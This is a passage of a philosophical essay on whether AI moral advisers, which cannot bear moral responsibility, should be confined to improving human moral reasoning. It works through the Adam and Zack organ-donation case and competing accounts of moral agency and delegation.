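# Should AI moral advisers that cannot bear responsibility be limited to improving human moral reasoning?

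## What an artificial moral adviser is and what the dispute is about

An artificial moral adviser is an AI system that helps a person decide what is morally right by offering information, questions, reasons or recommendations. Philosophers have proposed such systems since the mid-2010s, mostly to counter the bias, haste and ignorance that impair ordinary moral choices. They disagree about how far the help should go. Some argue that an artificial adviser is not a moral agent and cannot bear responsibility for the results of its advice, and that people should therefore use it only to improve their reasoning, never to make their decisions. Others would let it state what a person ought to do, and a few would let its output take effect without anyone reconsidering the case.

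### Adam and Zack

Two papers in this debate share an invented case, which Sparrow (2021) introduced in *Why machines cannot be moral*. Adam is an only child whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions. If Adam tells the doctors to attempt nothing further, Zack will most likely die, and surgeons could use his organs to save three people. If the doctors do all they can, Zack will most likely survive and live another decade with a reduced quality of life. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, but in his own life he has often favoured those close to him. Adam loves his father and does not know what to do. A friend reminds him of a new phone app that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of ethicists would give. Its makers trained it on ethics journals and interviews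 with professional ethicists. Adam installs the app, does what it recommends and sleeps well that night.

Sparrow calls this "a caricature of moral reasoning", and he compares Adam with two other men to show why. Brian uses an app to work out the compound interest on a mortgage. Charles takes a noisy car to a garage and acts on the engineer's diagnosis without further thought. Neither seems foolish, and if the advice turned out to be wrong, each could say that he had chosen sensibly on the information he had. Sparrow thinks Adam could not say the same, because any remorse would be about his own decision, however good the app was. Anyone who shares this reaction needs to explain the difference. The explanation cannot be that the app is a poor copy of expert opinion, because Sparrow has stipulated that it is an excellent one.

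Constantinescu, Vică and colleagues (2022) adapted the case in *Blame It on the AI?* In their version, Zack consistently puts the interests of others before his own. Treatment now offers him only a chance of survival, followed by ten years at a low quality of life. In the new app, moral experts have set some basic filters, Adam enters his own principles and preferences, and the software recommends the options that best satisfy both. Adam again does what it suggests.

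In Sparrow's version, Zack left mixed evidence about what he would have wanted, but in the altered version he leans fairly clearly towards donation. The app has also changed. Sparrow's Adam relies on the opinions of strangers, while the later app works out what Adam's own values imply, so it is harder to accuse him of leaving the moral judgement to someone else. However, it applies the son's values to a choice about his father, and people who decide for an unconscious relative usually have to ask what the relative would have wanted. Neither version includes the app's recommendation, but this hardly matters to the argument because the complaint is about how Adam reached his decision.

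Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed the personalised app in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, mostly for everyday choices such as which bin to put a paper cup in, which eggs to buy or which restaurant to book. They would have programmers prevent it from advising people to kill or steal, and they want users to know that it cannot advise on when to kill, though they expect that more sophisticated versions might one day recognise the rare exceptions. Philosophers dispute whether withholding treatment from a man like Zack amounts to killing him, so his case, which is now used to illustrate the design, is at the edge of what the app was meant for.

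### Five roles

Constantinescu and colleagues define the adviser as a hypothetical assistant without a body, built on deep learning, that gives its users personalised moral counselling. "Counselling" covers a good deal. In Adam's case a system could do any of the following:

1. It could supply facts, such as how patients with Zack's injuries usually fare, or how many people his organs could save. Sparrow, for all his scepticism, agrees that facts of this kind help.
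2. It could ask questions. Did Zack ever talk about living with a disability? Would Adam choose differently if the three recipients were people he knew? A Socratic adviser works in this way and leaves the conclusion to the user.
3. It could lay out reasons on several sides: what a utilitarian would say about the three recipients, what a son owes a father, why a patient's silence does not amount to consent.
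4. It could give a verdict, that is, a statement of what Adam ought to do.
5. Its output could take effect unless someone objected. The hospital might, for example, stop active treatment a day after the system recommended it, if neither Adam nor a doctor had stepped in. This is delegation: arranging for people or machines to act on the output without anyone judging the case afresh.

Software can arrive at a verdict in a quite mechanical way. Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, proposed a "moral AI" tailored to its user, and Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, quotes the procedure at length. The user goes through a list of values, among them benevolence, legality, family relationships and maximising net utility, and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. For every course of action, the system then estimates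 how far it upholds or compromises each value, on a scale from 1 (fully upholds) to −1 (fully compromises). It adjusts these figures by the weights and suggests the best option. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

score of an action = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where each w is the user's weight for a value and each v is how well the action serves it. Suppose that Adam gives family a weight of 1 and net utility a weight of 0.5, and that treating Zack fully upholds the first and fully compromises the second. Treatment scores 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Letting Zack die scores −0.5, so the system recommends treatment. If Adam had entered the two weights the other way round, it would have recommended letting him die. A great deal then hangs on two numbers that Adam may have typed in months earlier, with no hospital in mind. The system would also revise the weights in the light of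 what he does, so that a user who repeatedly put legality above fairness would find later advice shifting the same way.

Most proposals mix several roles. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser asks questions, mainly to learn what the user values. It can then rank the options by how well they fit those values and mark the best fit. The line between the earlier roles and giving a verdict is also not always clear. If the software showed Adam six moving facts about the three recipients and one about his father, that selection would steer him toward the recipients much as a recommendation would.

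### Agency, responsibility and enhancement

A moral agent is a being whose acts can be morally right or wrong, and whom others can appropriately praise or blame for them. Healthy adults are the standard example. A cat that kills a songbird does harm, but nobody seriously thinks it has done wrong. Constantinescu and colleagues set four conditions for moral agency (causation, freedom, knowledge and deliberation) and conclude that an artificial adviser meets none of them.

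Some papers use "AMA" to mean artificial moral adviser, and others use it to mean artificial moral agent. The overlap is unfortunate because whether an adviser could be an agent is one of the points in dispute.

In this debate, being morally responsible for an outcome means being a fitting target of praise or blame for it. Helping to cause the outcome is not enough, since black ice causes crashes and no one blames the ice. Sparrow warns against confusing moral responsibility with legal responsibility, because the law sometimes holds people strictly liable for what others did, whether or not they were personally at fault. A court could therefore make a developer pay for the results of bad advice without deciding whether anyone deserved moral blame.

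Moral enhancement means making a person morally better. The phrase first became familiar from proposals to do this biomedically, for example with drugs that reduce aggression or racial bias. Giubilini and Savulescu offer their software partly as an alternative for people who object to tampering with the body. Accounts differ on whether becoming morally better requires better motives or better reasoning, or whether better conduct is enough. Suppose Adam's app always led him to do the right thing, but he never saw why it was right. If better conduct is enough, the app has enhanced him. On the other accounts, it has done little or nothing for him, though it may have benefited other people.

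### The question, and what "weak" moral AI includes

Constantinescu and colleagues argue that artificial moral advisers are not moral agents, and that users bear the responsibility for what they do after being advised. They conclude that we should confine the use of advisers to "moral enhancement". In their view, an adviser should be an "enabler" that helps users understand their situation and deliberate for themselves. People should not use it for offloading, which means handing one's moral deliberation, or the responsibility for its result, to someone or something else.

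Constantinescu and colleagues give the example of a researcher choosing among five lines of experiments, each with different consequences for society. The adviser sets out the likely implications of each line and, through dialogue, helps the researcher assess them against several ethical frameworks. The researcher then decides how much weight to give the results of that dialogue and is responsible for the choice. Constantinescu and colleagues contrast this with software that provides one solution or a list of them. Of the five roles, they welcome providing facts, questions and reasons, but not giving a verdict.

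The case for limiting moral advisers to improving human reasoning needs more than the premise that the user bears responsibility and the tool does not. That is equally true of a mortgage calculator, and no one wants to limit calculators to improving people's arithmetic. The case needs a further premise, about what is special in moral decisions or about what happens to people who stop making them. Sparrow offers one when he argues that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person in a way that a sum does not.

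Constantinescu and colleagues also claim support from Savulescu and Maslen, who distinguished strong from weak moral AI and recommended the weak kind. Weak moral AI gathers, computes and updates data to help people make moral decisions. As Klincewicz explains it, the goal of strong moral AI would presumably be moral agency, or at least a human level of moral reasoning. According to Constantinescu and colleagues, Savulescu and Maslen rejected strong moral AI because it might undermine human freedom.

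Someone can reject strong moral AI altogether and still want a machine that tells Adam what to do. The weak system that Savulescu and Maslen describe has four parts: a monitor of the user's surroundings, a prompter that points out morally important situations, an observer of the user's behaviour, and an adviser. The adviser does the weighted scoring and suggests the best course of action, which is a verdict by any ordinary standard. "Weak" describes how sophisticated the software is, not what people may use it for.

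### Three positions

The enhancement-only view holds that people should use an artificial moral adviser to help them reason morally, not to settle what they do. The view is appealing because people learn to judge well by judging, so someone who has always asked the adviser will be poorly placed when it is wrong or has been given the wrong facts. *Rage against the authority machines* adds that advice built on principles a user chose in the past may help that person do more good overall, but it does not make them care more about doing good or prepare them for an experience that overturns those principles. The paper calls a system that gives recommendations without reasons an "authority machine".

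A more permissive position lets the adviser give verdicts as long as the person makes the decision. Giubilini and Savulescu start from how people fall short of standards they already hold. For example, a shopper who cares about animals buys the wrong eggs because the packaging is misleading and there is no time to investigate. If software has worked out which eggs fit the shopper's own values, it seems perverse to stop it from giving the answer. The verdict is also conditional on the user's values ("if these are your principles, you ought to do this"), and the user remains free to ignore it. A surprising verdict may also lead the user to reflect. A committed utilitarian told to give away most of their income might decide to give a third instead, or might conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding.

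Giubilini and Savulescu describe all this as moral enhancement, so they could accept the demand to "confine" advisers to enhancement and still let them issue verdicts. The term therefore doesn't resolve the dispute, which is about whether getting an answer can be part of becoming morally better.

Klincewicz wants firmer verdicts. He imagines John, a racist who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese man and does not report it. An adviser that works from John's own values is unlikely to change this, because John can give justice and benevolence the highest rating and still find reasons why they do not apply to Chinese people. Klincewicz therefore proposes software that argues from moral theories such as Kant's and can answer "should I report this?" with a yes or no and its reasons. He adds that such a system could take advantage of the sometimes undue trust that people place in automated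 technology. This is a difficulty for the permissive position, because if the advice works by people trusting the machine more than they should, the condition that the person decides is only weakly met.

The last position allows delegation in some cases, and its best examples are decisions that no one has time to make. Sparrow describes driverless cars that cannot avoid a collision and have a fraction of a second to "choose" whom to hit. Links to a human supervisor may be too slow or unreliable, so the onboard computer has to make the choice. He thinks the designers or users are responsible for what the car does, and he does not conclude that the car is a moral agent. Where the stakes are high enough, he thinks this responsibility may be a strong reason not to use AI at all. Formosa and Ryan are more hopeful. They reviewed the arguments for and against building artificial moral agents and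 found strong reasons to continue developing them responsibly. Building such machines is not the same as letting one decide for Adam, but anyone who thinks software can acquire real moral skill has less reason to insist that a person redo the reasoning in every case.

*AI Moral Enhancement* makes a related distinction between "auxiliary" proposals, in which AI supplements human moral judgment, and "exhaustive" ones, in which AI would replace it. It places proposals such as Dietrich's at the exhaustive extreme, where the AI is an oracle that reliably gives the right answers. Few people in the debate go that far. The case for delegation is more defensible when made piecemeal, according to the type of decision, the time available and how well people decide on their own.

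### From imagined apps to general chatbots

In 2017 the closest example of a working adviser that Giubilini and Savulescu could cite was a phone app from the Humane Eating Project in the United States, which finds restaurants serving vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised food. Five years later Constantinescu and colleagues still called the adviser hypothetical, though they thought developers could build one in the near future. General-purpose chatbots have since become available. Their developers did not build them as moral advisers, but someone in Adam's position can describe the ward, the prognosis and the father to one and get a reply within seconds.

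This changes what a limit on advisers would involve. The philosophers' designs are separate products, so a hospital or regulator could in principle approve a Socratic one and reject one that gives verdicts. A general chatbot can take on the first four roles in a single conversation. It can report survival rates, ask what Zack cared about, set out the case for each choice and, if Adam presses, recommend one. It doesn't start with a questionnaire about his values, so the moral outlook behind its reply comes from its training and whatever he has mentioned. Anyone who wants to limit a chatbot to improving moral reasoning has to change how developers train it to respond or how people use it. A developer who took the enhancement-only view seriously would have to decide how the chatbot should respond when an exhausted son has read all the arguments and types that he only wants to know what to do.

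## Why an AI adviser is said not to be a moral agent

According to the enhancement-only view, when an exhausted son asks a chatbot for an answer, the chatbot bears no responsibility for its reply. Constantinescu and colleagues defend this claim with four conditions for moral agency, which they draw from Aristotle and turn into the Moral Responsibility Test. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion with different arguments, though a few think that software could be a moral agent.

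### Aristotle's conditions

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* Aristotle works out when people deserve blame largely by looking at excuses. People act involuntarily if the cause lies outside them, as when the wind carries a ship's crew off course, or if they could not reasonably have known what they were doing. Someone who unknowingly gives a thirsty man a poisoned drink has the second excuse, as long as he regrets the result. A drunk does not have it, because his ignorance is his own fault.

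Compulsion is harder to classify. If a man does something shameful because a tyrant threatens to kill his family otherwise, he still acts, and in a sense he wants to, given the alternative. Aristotle calls such acts mixed. As Constantinescu and colleagues read Aristotle, the man escapes blame only if he takes no pleasure in the act, the pressure is more than a human being could resist, and the act does less harm than refusing would.

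Turned around, these excuses give three conditions for acting voluntarily: the action starts with the agent, the agent knows the circumstances, and no one is coercing the agent. Aristotle adds that the agent must act on a deliberate decision (*prohairesis*), reached by thinking beforehand, which children and animals cannot do. Some scholars think he required only voluntariness, though on their reading being voluntary already includes deliberation. Constantinescu and colleagues restate the conditions as follows:

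1. Causation: the entity brings about an outcome through an action, or a failure to act, that it initiated and controlled.
2. Freedom: it acts on its own will and intention, without physical or psychological coercion.
3. Knowledge: it knows the relevant details of the situation.
4. Deliberation: it can morally evaluate what it does, or fails to do, in relation to a purpose.

They think the order of the conditions matters. The first two make something an agent, and the other two make it a moral agent. They complain that writers on AI tend to go straight to whether a machine could have moral knowledge, although nothing can act rightly or wrongly if it cannot act at all. Their flowchart therefore puts the questions in sequence, and a "no" at any point ends the test. They also wrote the test as a short program, so that an adviser could take Adam through the questions and help him find out how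 far he is responsible for what he is about to do.

Responsibility also comes in degrees. If Adam has heard only half the prognosis, he meets the knowledge condition less fully and deserves less blame for a bad choice. Constantinescu and colleagues give no formula for the threshold and recommend treating the conditions as rules of thumb. They also say that only an entity able to meet all four conditions fully is a moral agent. This is compatible with degrees of responsibility if we distinguish having a capacity from being able to use it on a given occasion, but the yes-or-no flowchart does not include that distinction.

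Good advice can increase the user's responsibility. Someone who has consulted a helpful adviser knows more and has deliberated better, so he deserves more blame for choosing wrongly and more praise for choosing well than someone without that help. Aristotle blames a drunk for his ignorance because he could have avoided getting drunk, which suggests that people who avoid advice to escape blame are also to blame for what they don't know.

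### Causing, choosing and knowing

Suppose Adam is undecided, the adviser recommends letting his father die, and Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment. Constantinescu and colleagues deny that the adviser caused the death. They argue that Adam set the purpose, opened the app and gave his consent, so the adviser was at most an instrument. They accept that advice may make him more likely to choose one option, but they think what matters is who initiates and controls the action.

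Most of this would also be true if Adam had gone to the hospital chaplain. He would have sought the chaplain out and given the consent himself, yet people can still blame a chaplain for terrible advice. The paper's answer is that a human adviser can act for purposes of his own and offer perspectives that no one set in advance. That is a real difference, but it has nothing to do with who spoke to the doctors. Giving advice is also an act in itself, so the fact that Adam acted last does little to settle whether the adviser is responsible for its recommendation, as opposed to Zack's death. The causation condition therefore depends heavily on whether the adviser has purposes of its own.

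Constantinescu and colleagues think the app does not meet the freedom condition. It works from training data that other people supplied, filters that experts set and preferences that Adam entered, and people decided its purpose. To distinguish influence from coercion, they describe two voters. One reads an article praising a candidate and votes for that candidate. The other votes the same way because someone has threatened to kill him if he doesn't. They think the app resembles the threatened voter because others have restricted its options so severely.

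I doubt that many readers will find the comparison convincing.

A threat makes someone do what they otherwise would not, but nobody supposes that the app would prefer to give different advice. The threatened voter also remains a moral agent who has an excuse for one vote, whereas the paper has to show that the adviser is not the kind of thing that could need an excuse. If being formed by other people counted as coercion, hardly anyone would be free. Adam, for example, did not choose his native language, his schooling or the utilitarian arguments he presumably heard.

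Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, makes a better comparison, between design and covert manipulation. Suppose X wants Z to suffer and will step in if Y tries to spare Z. Y can still be responsible for harming Z if Y genuinely wanted to. Now suppose X secretly alters Y's beliefs and desires so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything else. Y feels free, but Courtenage thinks Y is no longer responsible. He argues that a machine is permanently in this position because its design determines what it seeks and how it chooses.

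Adding randomness does not change this, in his view. A person who rolls a die to make a decision has chosen to rely on the die, but a machine's designers made that choice for it. Letting the machine rewrite its own code does not change this either, because it would assess the changes by standards that came from the original design.

The argument about rewriting code seems to rule out responsibility for many people as well. If a woman whose parents raised her to run the family firm and want nothing else reconsiders at thirty, she does so with a mind they helped to form, but most people would still hold her responsible for her decision. Courtenage does allow that influence comes in degrees. He suggests that a machine with a sufficiently general design might be free enough to be responsible, though he cannot say where the threshold lies.

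A general chatbot has a much broader purpose than Adam's app, and its developers did not decide in advance what it should tell him. But they can test its answers and retrain it until they are satisfied, which gives them more control than any parent has over a child. The freedom condition probably still counts against a chatbot because its makers can shape it so thoroughly. Learning from data that other people produced would not be enough reason to say it lacks freedom.

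The argument about the knowledge condition has held up less well. In 2022 Constantinescu and colleagues argued that the adviser relies on what Adam tells it and would miss important facts about Zack unless someone had programmed it to ask. Current chatbots can ask follow-up questions that no one scripted, and Adam could tell one about his father at length. Some can also keep information from earlier conversations, search for medical evidence and read documents that a user uploads.

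The AI adviser would still miss things, but so would a friend he telephoned. By the paper's standard, even human beings need to know only what someone could reasonably know in the circumstances. A system with memory, search tools and a long conversation to draw on may be better informed, by that standard, than many human advisers. It may also be confidently wrong about the prognosis. That is a serious defect in an adviser, but human advisers share it and are still moral agents.

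Constantinescu and colleagues' second argument does not depend on access to facts. They argue that even an app that could register tone of voice and facial expressions would lack the personal history that helps a human adviser sense which questions to ask. More memory would not obviously give it one, because a record of Adam's conversations is not a life of the app's own. But if the app asks the right questions anyway, it is hard to see why lacking a personal history should count as lacking knowledge. It seems more relevant to whether the app can deliberate.

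### Does deliberation require experience?

Constantinescu and colleagues argue that moral deliberation requires experience and a moral personality. For Aristotle, good deliberation requires practical wisdom (*phronesis*), which people acquire by dealing with particular situations, since no one can apply general rules to them mechanically. The point about rules is a good objection to software that follows a rulebook, but it has less force against systems that learn from examples. The claim that deliberation requires experience is more fundamental, and several philosophers have defended versions of it.

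According to Constantinescu and colleagues, Himma (2009) holds that a moral agent must be able to choose freely and deliberate about what it ought to do, and that both involve consciousness. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues more specifically that moral agency requires sentience, which she defines as, at a minimum, the capacity to experience pleasure and pain. Her moral zombies are imaginary creatures that behave exactly as people do, giving to charity or betraying their friends, but feel nothing. She thinks that algorithms resemble these zombies in some of their functions, and that neither can be moral agents.

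One of her examples is a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. She argues that the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, because it has no desires and does not know what aching arms feel like. It is only following an instruction. Someone must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it, and a being that feels nothing cannot value anything or act for moral reasons. On this account, the adviser can list Zack's suffering as a consideration and give it a weight, but his suffering does not matter to it.

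Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, denies that moral agency requires feeling. She divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities: noticing the morally relevant features of a situation, treating them as counting for or against an action, and changing a decision when the reasons change. In her example, Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure no one. He has to notice the possible injury and count it against the shorter route, and Semler sees no need for feeling in either step.

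Semler gives a similar answer about pain. Something that had never felt pain would not fully possess the concept, but it could know that those in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. She thinks this is enough to know one's obligations. For moral understanding, she borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, which includes following someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong, explaining it in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. These abilities involve reasoning, and none obviously involves experience.

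Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, also argues that consciousness is not a condition of moral agency, because people competently judge who is a moral agent without first establishing who is conscious. An opponent can reply that people do know that other humans are conscious, so Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much harder to determine. The argument is suggestive but hardly decisive. A concept can have a condition that is difficult to check, and people may be competent at judging moral agency only because they have mostly had to judge other people.

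Véliz also claims that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only reprogramme it. Chatbots make this claim harder to defend. If Adam mentions that his father once said he would hate to live in a nursing home, a chatbot may revise its recommendation and explain why, although nobody has reprogrammed it. Véliz could reply that the chatbot is responding to Adam's words and not to the reason they express. That may be right, but the chatbot's behaviour can no longer settle the dispute, which now depends on its internal processes.

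Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that only an agent capable of commitment can be morally responsible. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is malfunctioning, but it isn't mistaken in the way a person is who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard, because the reading means something only to us. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect.

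Keshet bases this claim on how language models work. At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling procedure picks one. The same question can therefore get different answers, but Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, because the model does not endorse any of the answers. He thinks the same is true of reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps before they answer. A model may generate several explanations and select the most frequent or consistent one, but it does not recognise them as competing reasons.

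Keshet is persuasive about randomness, but his broader argument is weaker, for two reasons. First, he describes training as learning to predict the next token of human text, and says it involves no sampling. That fits the first stage, but developers also train current models by reinforcement learning, which rewards the better answers among those the model samples. Second, and more importantly, describing the mechanism does not rule out that something in it amounts to weighing reasons. One could describe Adam's brain as cells passing electrical and chemical signals, without mentioning his love for his father. Keshet allows that genuine thought may have a physical basis, so he needs to explain why this mechanism could not provide one.

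Another reason for doubt does not depend on theories of mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these models can generate answers from several, possibly incompatible, moral perspectives and have no stable standpoint. Suppose that Adam and a sister separately gave the same chatbot the same facts and got opposite recommendations, each with good reasons attached. Either answer might look like deliberation, but together they would suggest that the chatbot had no settled view of what mattered. Semler could accept this evidence without changing her argument, because she claims only that a non-conscious moral agent is possible and does not commit herself to the claim that existing systems even possess concepts.

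### The comparison with corporations

People already blame some things that have no feelings. If a chemicals company dumps untreated waste in a river, people boycott the company itself, even if they can't name anyone who works there. List (2021) compares artificial systems with organised groups such as companies. Constantinescu and colleagues quote his suggestion that AI systems which need little or no human input while in use are "new loci of agency". He treats consciousness separately. If artificial systems ever had it, he thinks there might be a case for giving them a stronger moral status, but he regards this as very hypothetical.

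Courtenage sets out the comparison between companies and machines in detail before he rejects it. A company has procedures for identifying options, ranking them and carrying out the one it selects. Its plans and budgets represent how things are and how it wants them to be, and its policies can include a concept of harm. A machine may have counterparts to all of these. It can rank possible actions, represent the world and its goals in memory, and use a definition of harm or learn one from examples. If these functions are enough to make a company responsible, it seems arbitrary to say they are not enough for a machine.

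Courtenage does not think AI advisers fail to be moral agents because they lack consciousness. He observes that small children and people with dementia are conscious but not normally responsible, and that companies are responsible but not conscious. The first observation is consistent with Véliz's view, which is only that sentience is necessary for moral agency. The second is more relevant, but Semler notes that a defender of the consciousness requirement can appeal to the conscious people in a company.

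Courtenage also appeals to these people, but for their freedom. Founders design a company much as engineers design a machine, but covert manipulation does not excuse the company as it does the machine, because the company's will depends partly on the wills of its members, whom the founders did not design. For example, a board can adopt environmental goals because its members care about rivers. A machine has users, developers and supervisors, but they are not part of it, so its will remains bound by its design.

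This is a reasonable place to draw the line, although it seems to make the company's responsibility depend on that of its directors. Courtenage would have to accept that if the directors gradually handed every decision to software, the company would presumably become less responsible, even if it acted no differently. By this standard, Adam's adviser is fairly clearly not a moral agent, since no human being is part of it in the way that directors are part of a company. The experts who set its filters are more like the company's founders.

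Gudmunsen agrees that design is the main obstacle. He argues that a moral agent must have intentional states such as beliefs, respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous, and he thinks artificial systems could in principle have all three. The difficulty is combining responsiveness to moral reasons with autonomy. He describes a "moral decision machine" that responds to moral reasons but is not responsible, because it relies on moral deference, taking its moral views from others. Sparrow's version of Adam's app, which reproduces the opinions of a panel of ethicists, looks like a clear example of such a machine.

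Gudmunsen thinks the most promising way to give artificial agents autonomy as well would be to let them evolve, as human beings did, so that their values were not simply the ones a designer had chosen. He concludes that no artificial agent is yet a moral agent. An evolved system would have moral values of its own. Gudmunsen welcomes this because a non-human perspective might expose human biases, but Adam might not want advice from such a system on whether his father should live.

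### Agency without responsibility, and moral factors

*Constantinescu and colleagues* treat moral agency and moral responsibility as going together.

In an influential 2004 article, Floridi and Sanders separated moral agency from moral responsibility, defending what they called "mind-less morality". As Courtenage reports their position, an artificial agent can be the source of morally good or bad actions if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive. They count it as free because it could have acted differently, but they do not think anyone can blame it, because it has no psychology. On this view, a chatbot that gives Adam cruel advice might have done wrong without being to blame.

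Véliz objects that this sort of autonomy is too common to be interesting, since a tornado also operates without human help. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, thinks we should judge a concept by its usefulness, and asks what we would lose by broadening the concept of a moral agent. On the standard conception, moral agents can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, others expect them to behave morally, and they are responsible for what they do. Floridi and Sanders drop responsibility, which Brey considers too central to give up. He would prefer to call an artificial system with only the first two features a "quasi-moral agent".

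He is equally critical of philosophers who treat even simple objects as agents. A speed bump makes drivers slow down, much as a police officer does, but the intention belongs to the people who installed it. Brey uses the term "moral factor" for anything that helps shape a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour. The speed bump is an intentional factor, while a pothole with the same effect is an accidental one. Factors can be positive or negative, depending on whether they help uphold a moral principle, and people can be factors too.

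The category of moral factor suits AI advisers well. Adam's app is a moral factor whose makers intended it to influence behaviour. If it gave more weight to family than anyone intended, that bias would be an accidental factor in what happened to Zack. Brey can therefore say that the app mattered a great deal without saying that it deserves blame. The category also draws attention to what people could change, including the software, the hospital's procedures and the friend's recommendation of the app.

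However, Brey's contrast between people and artefacts needs some updating. He says we can argue with people and try to convince them, whereas we can deal with a speed bump only physically. But people argue every day with chatbots, which are also artefacts. Brey did expect some systems to acquire a capacity for moral decision-making, and a chatbot may be close to what he meant by a quasi-moral agent. He thought even these systems would probably lack free will and the capacity to feel blame.

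### What the accounts imply for an adviser

The premise that an adviser is not a moral agent and cannot bear responsibility contains two claims, and some accounts support only one of them.

| Account | What it requires | An adviser today | A future adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantinescu and colleagues | Causation, freedom, knowledge and deliberation | Not an agent, not responsible | No, for the foreseeable future |
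| Himma; Véliz | Consciousness or sentience | Not a moral agent | Only if it were conscious or could feel |
| Keshet | Thoughts and actions that are its own | Not responsible | Not if it works like today's language models |
| Floridi and Sanders | Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability for agency | Possibly an agent, not responsible | Much the same |
| List | Functions like those of an organised group | Depends on how independently it runs | Possibly responsible |
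| Courtenage | Control that its design does not determine | Not responsible | Only if its design were weak enough |
| Gudmunsen | Intentional states, responsiveness to moral reasons, autonomy | Not a moral agent | Yes, most likely through evolution |
| Semler | Action, moral concepts, responsiveness to reasons, understanding | Left open | Possible without consciousness |
| Brey | Moral deliberation, answering to moral standards, responsibility | A moral factor, at most a quasi-moral agent | Probably not a full moral agent |

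Most of these accounts support the claim that the AI advisers people can use now cannot bear responsibility, including some by people who think artificial moral agents are possible. The claim that these advisers are not moral agents is less secure, because Floridi and Sanders would reject it for any adviser that met their conditions. Defenders of the enhancement-only view need not settle that disagreement, because they mainly want to establish that Adam cannot pass the blame to his app.

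It is less certain how long AI advisers will remain unable to bear responsibility. If Véliz is right, better reasoning will never make an adviser responsible, so a limit based on that inability could be permanent. If Courtenage or Gudmunsen is right, the inability results from how people currently build these systems, and the limit would need reviewing as designs changed.

List's account raises a different difficulty for the premise that an AI adviser is not a moral agent, because his claim concerns systems that run with little or no human input. A hospital system that monitored patients and stopped treatment unless someone objected would be a much better candidate for moral agency than an adviser that answers Adam's questions and leaves the choice to him. So on List's view, the premise is harder to defend for the delegated systems that supporters of the enhancement-only view most want to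 rule out than for the advisers they already accept.

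## Whether lacking responsibility rules out making decisions

Suppose that Adam's adviser cannot bear moral responsibility, as most accounts of moral agency imply. Does it follow that he must not let it decide whether the doctors treat his father? *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation that makes a similar argument about computers. According to the slide, a computer can never be held accountable, and therefore "must never make a management decision". This inference needs some explanation.

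### The argument in steps

In full, the argument from responsibility to the enhancement-only view might go like this:

1. An artificial moral adviser cannot bear moral responsibility.
2. People may hand a moral decision only to something that can bear responsibility for it.
3. So people may not hand moral decisions to an artificial moral adviser.
4. An adviser that helps someone deliberate does not take over the decision.
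5. So people should use an artificial moral adviser only to help them deliberate.

Step 3 follows from the two premises before it, but the final step does not follow from the earlier ones. Suppose the app tells Adam that he ought to let his father die, and he spends the evening looking for faults in its reasons before he agrees. Adam received a verdict but still made the decision himself. If the argument works, it rules out delegating decisions to the app and probably also doing whatever it recommends. It does not rule out Giubilini and Savulescu's position, on which the adviser may give verdicts as long as the person decides. To rule out verdicts as well, a supporter would have to add that people who receive one tend to stop deliberating. That is a psychological claim, and the adviser's inability to bear responsibility is no evidence for it.

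Premise 2 is plausible because people usually hand decisions to other people, who can answer for them. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes two farmers who both want to divide a field fairly but disagree about what is fair. They go to an arbitrator and let her decision replace their own reasoning. She would not help them by simply telling them to be fair. Danaher takes the example from a discussion of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought legal authorities exist mainly to make decisions that people can use in place of their own reasoning.

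If the arbitrator takes a bribe, the farmers can blame her. But they also have other good reasons to go to her: she is impartial, she knows about land, and both sides have agreed to accept the result. The example doesn't show which of these facts makes the arrangement permissible. A defender of premise 2 has to say that it would be wrong to rely on something equally impartial and competent that could not take the blame.

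### What Constantinescu and colleagues say about offloading

Constantinescu and colleagues do not state premise 2. They object to offloading in two other ways, which they do not always keep apart.

One objection is that people who use an adviser to hand over responsibility mistakenly suppose that the adviser can bear it. If the account of moral agency behind this objection is right, so is the objection, because Adam cannot pass his responsibility to something that is unable to receive it. But then the transfer is impossible, and there is little point in forbidding people to do what they can't do anyway. The sensible advice would be that Adam should not deceive himself about who is responsible.

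Their other objection is to handing over deliberation. They argue that anyone who does this presupposes that the adviser reasons better about morality than people do, and so treats it as a moral agent. They conclude that, because it is not a moral agent, people have no good grounds for fully offloading their deliberation onto it.

It is hard to see why an adviser must be an agent to be worth relying on. Imagine that a hospital's ethics committee reviews 500 difficult cases, each a year after the decision, when everyone has had time to reflect, and records what it now thinks the staff should have done. Software that sees only the original facts matches the committee's later view in 480 cases, while the doctors' own first judgements match it in 400. A doctor who relied on the software would be assuming that it tends to give the answers careful people reach after long reflection, but she would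 not have to assume that it deliberates or that anyone could blame it.

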